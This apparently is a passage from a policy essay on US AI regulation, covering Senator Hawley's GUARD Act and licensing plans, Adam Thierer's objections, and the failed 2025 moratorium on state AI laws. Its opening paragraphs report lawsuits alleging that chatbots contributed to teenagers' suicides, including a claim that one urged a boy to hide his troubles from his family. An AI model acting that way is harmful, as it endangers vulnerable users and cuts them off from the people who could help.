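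By then Megan Garcia had already sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, in October 2024 over the death of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The parents of Adam Raine, who was sixteen, later sued OpenAI over his death. In both cases, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, the teenager took his own life after forming an intimate "relationship" with a chatbot. Both families testified before Hawley's subcommittee in autumn 2025. In First Things, Hawley presents what ChatGPT told Raine as fact, but in his op-ed he attributes part of the account to the parents.

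Hawley's answer is the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, make chatbots disclose that they are neither human nor licensed professionals, and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it 22–0 on April 30, 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), also from his office, lists Tom Cotton, James Lankford and even Mike Lee as cosponsors. Thierer's horseshoe does not describe the vote well, because the middle of both parties supported the bill too.

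Free-market critics objected mainly to the bill's methods. R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* acknowledges "sobering cases" in which chatbots encouraged suicide, but argues that lawmakers proposed a ban before seriously discussing how to keep the benefits and reduce the harm. Brown (2026), a writer at Reason, pointed out that all chatbot users, including adults, would have to prove their identity, and that parents could not opt out. Hawley compares the age limit to those on driving and drinking, which society does not leave to each family. The Raine case also suggests a difficulty with relying on parents. If the chatbot did urge Raine to hide his troubles from his family, as they allege, they had no chance to make the choice that the critics want to protect.

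"Panic" implies fear out of proportion to the danger, and neither side has shown how often these conversations end in harm or how often they help. But if a chatbot contributes to a child's death, the harm is tangible and irreversible, which meets two of Thierer's conditions for precaution. He also requires the harm to be probable, and that is uncertain. Part of the bill could also fit his principle, because punishing a company whose product solicits a child to self-harm deals with a harm after it appears. Banning companions for all minors and checking every user's identity, however, are precautionary.

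### Licences for AI

In September 2023, before most of these disputes began, Hawley and Senator Blumenthal proposed a much broader system in a framework for a federal AI law. Companies developing "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To keep a licence, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, govern their data and report serious incidents. People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230 would not protect the companies.

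Thierer responded within days with an essay accusing the senators of escalating "the War on Computation". In R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), he wrote that America had managed the digital revolution without a "Federal Internet Agency" and did not need a Department of AI. He argued that Congress should use existing agencies and consider licensing only if other remedies fail.

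He and Neil Chilson had made the argument more fully that June in the Federalist Society's *The Problem with AI Licensing an FDA for Algorithms*. They argued that a specialised agency makes sense when a subject needs its own expertise, but that AI's risks in transport have little in common with its risks in music, and existing agencies already know those fields. An agency for all of AI, they argued, would end up regulating the whole economy. They also feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. The leading developers would help write the rules and could use them to raise their rivals' costs, which would likely hurt open-source developers, among others. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported Thierer's further objection that stopping people from training powerful models without permission would take "Orwellian" surveillance,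 and that China would probably not follow the same rules.

The framework addresses capture with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the agency's staff, but these would not stop companies from influencing officials through technical knowledge that only the companies have. The complaint about a regulator for the whole economy is less fair to the licensing rules, which cover only sophisticated general-purpose models and high-risk uses, though the framework's liability and disclosure rules apply to AI companies generally. In the scholarly study *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) support some of Thierer's doubts for different reasons. They found that a simple application of approval rules would suit advanced AI badly, because the product is hard to define and the harms are too uncertain to assign odds. But they thought better testing and experience with other rules could overcome some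 of these problems.

In *Is AI Policy Compromise Possible?*, published by the R Street Institute in December 2023, Thierer called the Blumenthal–Hawley plan the "most extreme" in Congress but accepted a bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar as a basis for compromise. Under that bill, developers of critical systems would certify their own compliance and file a risk assessment 30 days before release, and the Commerce Department could fine violators or block a system. Thierer wanted the bill narrowed but did not reject every check before release.

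In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced models to the Energy Department before deployment and fine those who did not comply $1 million a day. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking leading companies to voluntarily let the government review new models for security threats 30 days before release. Hours later, in a speech at an American Compass gala, Hawley attacked the direction of AI. The Dispatch, a conservative publication, interpreted the speech as an implicit rebuke to Vance.

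### Who would bear the cost?

In a 2025 essay, Thierer predicted that the new state AI rules "will do more to empower bureaucrats and trial lawyers than anything else". He also warned, as he often does, that they would badly hurt small tech companies.

The part about lawyers is largely right, and Hawley intends that result. In his 2025 speech, he called for repealing Section 230 to "open the courtroom doors". His AI LEAD Act would let people sue over harms that include "mental or psychological anguish". In October 2026, he and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) noted that his calls for regulation put him at odds with much of his party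 and the White House.

But Thierer's own approach also depends on lawyers. Dealing with harms after they appear requires someone to bring a case, and in 2023 he listed "court-based remedies" among the reasons not to create a new regulator. He can fairly object that anguish is a vague ground for a lawsuit. That objection is much weaker against the hacking bill, since a company suffers a concrete loss when an AI agent breaks into its systems.

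His evidence on little tech is thin. The essay gives no compliance costs, and the argument about capture that he makes with Chilson is theoretical. In his September 2025 testimony, *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer warned that a "regulatory cacophony" of conflicting state policies would chill competition and investment. That prediction concerns the whole market and does not show that the burden would fall hardest on small firms. To show that, he would need compliance costs for companies of different sizes, or a comparison of how many start-ups formed before and after such a law took effect.

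The claim is also more plausible for some rules than for others. Few start-ups could afford to train the kind of model the 2023 framework would license, but many could build a chatbot that the GUARD Act would cover. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition* argues that the cost of complying would shield large companies from competitors. Hawley himself courts those competitors. In April 2025 he criticized Big Tech's monopolistic tendencies at the Little Tech Competition Summit in Washington, according to his office's *Hawley Calls for 'Liberty and Prosperity-Enhancing' Future at Tech Conference* (2025).

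Hawley's 2019 bill on Section 230 set a threshold that spared smaller companies. A similar threshold for AI rules would meet much of Thierer's objection, but it could have exempted Character.AI, a start-up, and a small company's chatbot can hurt a child as badly as a large company's. Small companies are also less likely to be able to pay what a court awards, which is a serious weakness in relying on lawsuits after the harm.

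## Did the split defeat the ban on state AI laws?

State legislators were writing AI rules while Hawley and Blumenthal drafted federal ones. Thierer wanted Congress to stop the states, and in May 2024 he proposed a temporary moratorium. A year later the House passed a bill that would have kept states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years, but on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Thierer blamed the right's hostility to Big Tech, which certainly helped to defeat the ban. But it failed because one senator changed her mind. She had accepted a version of the ban only a day earlier, and she withdrew her support because of what it might do to laws protecting children and artists.

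### From a "learning period" to a ten-year ban

Thierer made the proposal in a short R Street essay attached to *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2024), his June testimony before Congress's Joint Economic Committee. He counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals and asked for a "learning period" in which policymakers could find out which problems needed new rules. He proposed barring the creation of a general-purpose AI regulator, a licensing scheme or open-ended liability for algorithms during that period. Federal law would also override state and local rules that interfered with a national market, with exceptions for some traditional state responsibilities such as education, insurance and policing. He did not say how many years the learning period should last.

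His main model was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce. The precedent is real but narrow, because a tax is much easier to define than AI regulation. Congress also made the tax ban permanent in 2016, so the example will not reassure people who have been told that a moratorium is only a pause.

In April 2025, Thierer repeated the idea to a working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. He would rather have had Congress override state barriers comprehensively, but he doubted that lawmakers could agree on a federal framework, so he offered a moratorium as "a way out of this predicament". The committee released its own moratorium text on a Sunday night in May, inside the tax and spending bill that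 Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. Thierer said he had written none of the language but praised it as "an ambitious approach", according to R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

The House text barred states and cities from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems", meaning software whose scores or recommendations strongly influence or replace human decisions. States could still enforce laws that treated AI like comparable products, and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Before the floor vote, the drafters also exempted laws with criminal penalties, partly so that states could keep enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

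Even the ban's supporters had trouble drawing the boundary. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, advised a state worried about AI discrimination in lending to strengthen its general law for "all automated decision-making systems". But automated decision systems were one of the three things the ban would have stopped states from regulating. Such a law would probably have survived only if it held human loan officers to the same standard.

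In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, Lichfield (2025) called the House ban much broader than Thierer's proposal, which he thought addressed only rules for AI developers. Most state AI laws limit how people use the technology, like Alabama's ban on deepfakes in political campaigns. Lichfield compared rules for developers to telling Ford what cars to build, and rules for users to telling drivers how fast they may go. He is right about the House text, but he makes Thierer's proposal sound a little narrower than it was. Thierer's April filing also wanted to stop laws like Colorado's on AI discrimination, which covers businesses that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. A clearer difference is that Thierer's learning period would also have restrained the federal government, while the House ban left Congress and federal agencies free to regulate.

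### The Senate deal and the vote

Supporters put the ban in a budget bill because such a bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most others need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. However, the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget, so Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money and renamed it a "temporary pause". The Senate parliamentarian accepted this, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. But the funding condition gave Republicans a new reason to object. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported that some disliked the risk to popular internet grants, and others thought their own states already had valuable AI laws.

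By late June, opponents of the ban included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also lists the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives. Hawley argued that federalism meant letting states try different rules. On Steve Bannon's podcast, the conservative activist Mike Davis told viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Davis also said he had texted Trump, urging him to stay neutral, while the White House AI adviser David Sacks and others pressed for the ban.

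Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had objected to the ban since May. Her state had passed a law against unauthorised AI imitations of artists' voices, and she did not want Congress to suspend it before passing its own protections. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted rules on child safety and creators' likenesses. The ban would apply only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal funding, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). The next day, Thierer published an article calling the deal a path forward.

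Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* gives the fullest account of what went wrong. LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis on Sunday night suggesting the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups sent it to Senate leaders on Monday, and Bannon and Davis reportedly began calling Blackburn's office. Late that day she withdrew her support, saying the provision could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in an amendment to remove it. The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 on Tuesday morning.

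Almost no senator would defend the ban on the morning of the vote, but the tally exaggerates how many opposed the idea or wanted states to regulate AI. According to Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025), only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against removing the ban, so all its other supporters voted to remove it. The Washington Times (2025) noted that Cruz voted to strike his own proposal. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes him acknowledging that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter". Once the deal had collapsed, a Republican who defended the ban would have gained nothing and given an opponent material for an attack ad.

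The same caution applies to Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Senate's best-known libertarian, who voted to remove the ban. Populism is not a plausible explanation for his vote, but the vote is weak evidence of his actual reasons because Cruz voted the same way. Paul also opposed the whole budget bill.

The House's 215–214 vote in May is no better a measure of support for the ban, because members were voting on a tax and spending bill that included it. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted for the bill and later said she had not known the ban was in it. She then opposed the ban, saying that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

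A small Republican split could defeat the ban. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the ban, only four Republicans had to join them. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine sponsored the amendment to do so, and Hawley would probably have voted for it. Cruz could perhaps have kept the ban after losing any one of them, but Blackburn's agreement had been his best chance of reassuring the others.

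### Was it Big Tech?

In AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, Thierer called "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among many Republicans "the differentiating factor". In R Street Institute's *Maga vs AI*, he said that some Republicans were still angry that tech platforms had removed Trump, and that a growing group of conservatives was "fundamentally suspicious of the benefits of technological innovation".

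Good evidence supports the first half of this. Davis's slogan was about monopolists, and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas celebrated the result by writing "This is how you take on big tech!" Trump's base appeared to see the ban as a secret Big Tech ploy, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Hostility to the companies also helps explain why so many Republicans resisted a measure that began with the support of the White House and both chambers' leaders. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because people can distrust Google without having a low opinion of innovation, and most of the Republican opponents said they wanted America to win the AI race.

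Blackburn accepted the compromise on Sunday and abandoned it on Monday because her understanding of the exemptions and the pressure on her had changed, not her dislike of Big Tech. Transformer calls the result a victory for anti-tech groups, which is close to Thierer's view, but notes that child safety and other near-term concerns motivated many of the groups that opposed the ban. Its writer guesses that a ban covering only state laws on extreme AI risks would have passed, and the Sunday agreement supports that guess. An exemption that plainly worked might have kept Blackburn's support, though it probably would not have satisfied Bannon or Davis.

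Critics on the left and right also blamed the drafting. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, said the bill's vague language reached further than Cruz's team claimed. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the free-market AEI, argued that supporters had contorted the measure to fit the budget process and that the result was not really a moratorium. Thierer's discussion of the defeat with Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (2025) covered procedural hurdles and confusing language as well as Republican divisions.

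Some opponents sincerely objected on states' rights grounds, but few rejected federal preemption altogether. Blackburn said that states must remain free to act "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation like the Kids Online Safety Act", which implies that she would accept preemption afterwards. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas who urged Cruz to drop the ban, also wanted some federal guardrails. They objected that Congress would remove state protections without replacing them.

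Frazier and Thierer answered that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws would still apply, and that Congress had also limited state taxes and telecommunications rules in the 1990s without writing a new regime to replace them. The historical point is fair, but it was never likely to persuade conservatives like Hawley, who think the light rules of the 1990s produced Big Tech.

Thierer's explanation therefore accounts well for the party's division but doesn't fully explain why the ban failed. The division gave Blackburn allies and made her retreat popular, but the ban's supporters could have written a narrower version or paired it with a federal law on children's safety. Either option would have required concessions, and Thierer himself has opposed the second.

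### Should California govern Texas?

Thierer made his fullest case for preemption after the defeat, in his September 2025 testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and Thierer argued that AI is plainly such commerce. California then had almost 50 AI measures pending and New York more than 130. He said a company that sells nationally has to meet the strictest standard in any large market, so "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Conservatives often praise the states as laboratories of democracy, where each can try a policy and others can learn from it. Thierer replies that no state can test a lighter rule if another state's rule applies everywhere.

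He also cited three Democratic governors who had complained about differing state rules. One was Jared Polis of Colorado, who had signed his state's AI law and then supported a moratorium.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had given a more tactical reason for acting early. He said states with privacy laws felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks" and had obstructed a federal one, and he expected the same with AI.

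Among the ban's conservative opponents, Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, replied that many industries already cope with different state and local rules. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told AP that everyone in the movement wanted to beat China but that "we have different prescriptions for doing so". In a Fox News column, he had warned that the ban would keep states from enforcing "commonsense safeguards" just as AI began to upend American society. Paxton proposed that Congress handle national security and interstate commerce while the states dealt with harms to their own residents. The legal scholar Hung (2026) objects to the ban's reach, asking what happens to self-government when a federal law threatens to "erase the space for any local voice" for a decade.

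Thierer's argument is strongest for rules on building the most advanced models. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so a California rule about training also affects Texans, who never voted for it. His argument is much weaker for rules on use. Tennessee can punish someone for cloning a singer's voice without restricting what people do in Texas, and a company can follow different hiring rules in Illinois and Indiana, as employers already do. The number of bills is also a poor measure of the patchwork, since most bills never become law and many that do are narrow.

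Thierer accepted part of this distinction in the testimony. He asked Congress to override state rules on frontier models and state requirements for audits or impact assessments meant to prevent algorithmic bias. States would still punish harmful uses under their general laws and decide how their own police, schools and election officials use AI. He suggested that federal standards bodies help states agree on common definitions for child-safety rules. This proposal is much narrower than the House text he had praised in May and fairly close to Paxton's position. He and Paxton would still disagree about whether a state may write a law specifically about AI to address a harm to its residents that existing law does not clearly cover.

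### Preemption since July 2025

Republicans kept trying to block state AI laws. Two days before Thierer testified, Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington introduced another temporary moratorium, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling officials to list burdensome state AI laws for the Attorney General to challenge. States that kept such laws could lose broadband funding, much as in Cruz's bill. The order also asked for a legislative proposal that would leave state child-safety laws alone, which suggests that the White House had taken Blackburn's objections into account.

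Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida led the Republican resistance. In November he had called the ban a subsidy to Big Tech and argued that it would stop states from protecting children. When Trump announced the coming executive order, DeSantis replied that such an order cannot preempt state legislation, although Congress could. He was right that the order cannot override state laws by itself. It depends on persuading judges or making states fear losing their grants.

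The Carnegie Endowment had thought a bipartisan compromise particularly unlikely after the 2025 defeat. But in June 2026, Obernolte published a draft bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had called the original ban "blanket immunity" for technology companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That is close to the distinction Thierer had drawn in his testimony, and it avoids much of what Blackburn objected to.

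Thierer was less willing to bargain over children's safety. That same month, press reports suggested that the White House was considering offering large technology firms some preemption in exchange for their support for a package of online safety bills. Thierer and Josh Withrow called this a bad deal that the companies should reject, in R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026). Their position is consistent with Thierer's support for the Cruz–Blackburn deal, which would have spared state child-safety laws without adding federal ones. But Blackburn had made a federal online safety law her condition for preemption, and if other Republicans agree with her, Thierer has ruled out the trade most likely to win them over.

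By September, Senate negotiators were attaching more federal regulation to a proposed override of state AI laws. The draft they were working on would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Thierer and Ed Tarnowski told Republicans that they could embrace American technological dominance or the growing alarmism about AI and data centres, but "cannot do both", in R Street Institute's *Republicans Should Appreciate How Data Centers Deliver on Their Priorities* (2026). The midterms a week later made a Republican preemption law even less likely.

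The main proposals in Congress in early December 2026 would not give Thierer what he wanted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three that would create a federal AI regulator and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One is Trahan's. Another, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before the release of an advanced model, the kind of rule Thierer designed his learning period to prevent. Only one of the three had a Republican backer. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) pointed out that any bill would also need to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. He saw this as a chance for a modest federal law. Until Congress passes a federal law, states can keep enforcing their AI laws unless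 the administration persuades a court to stop them.
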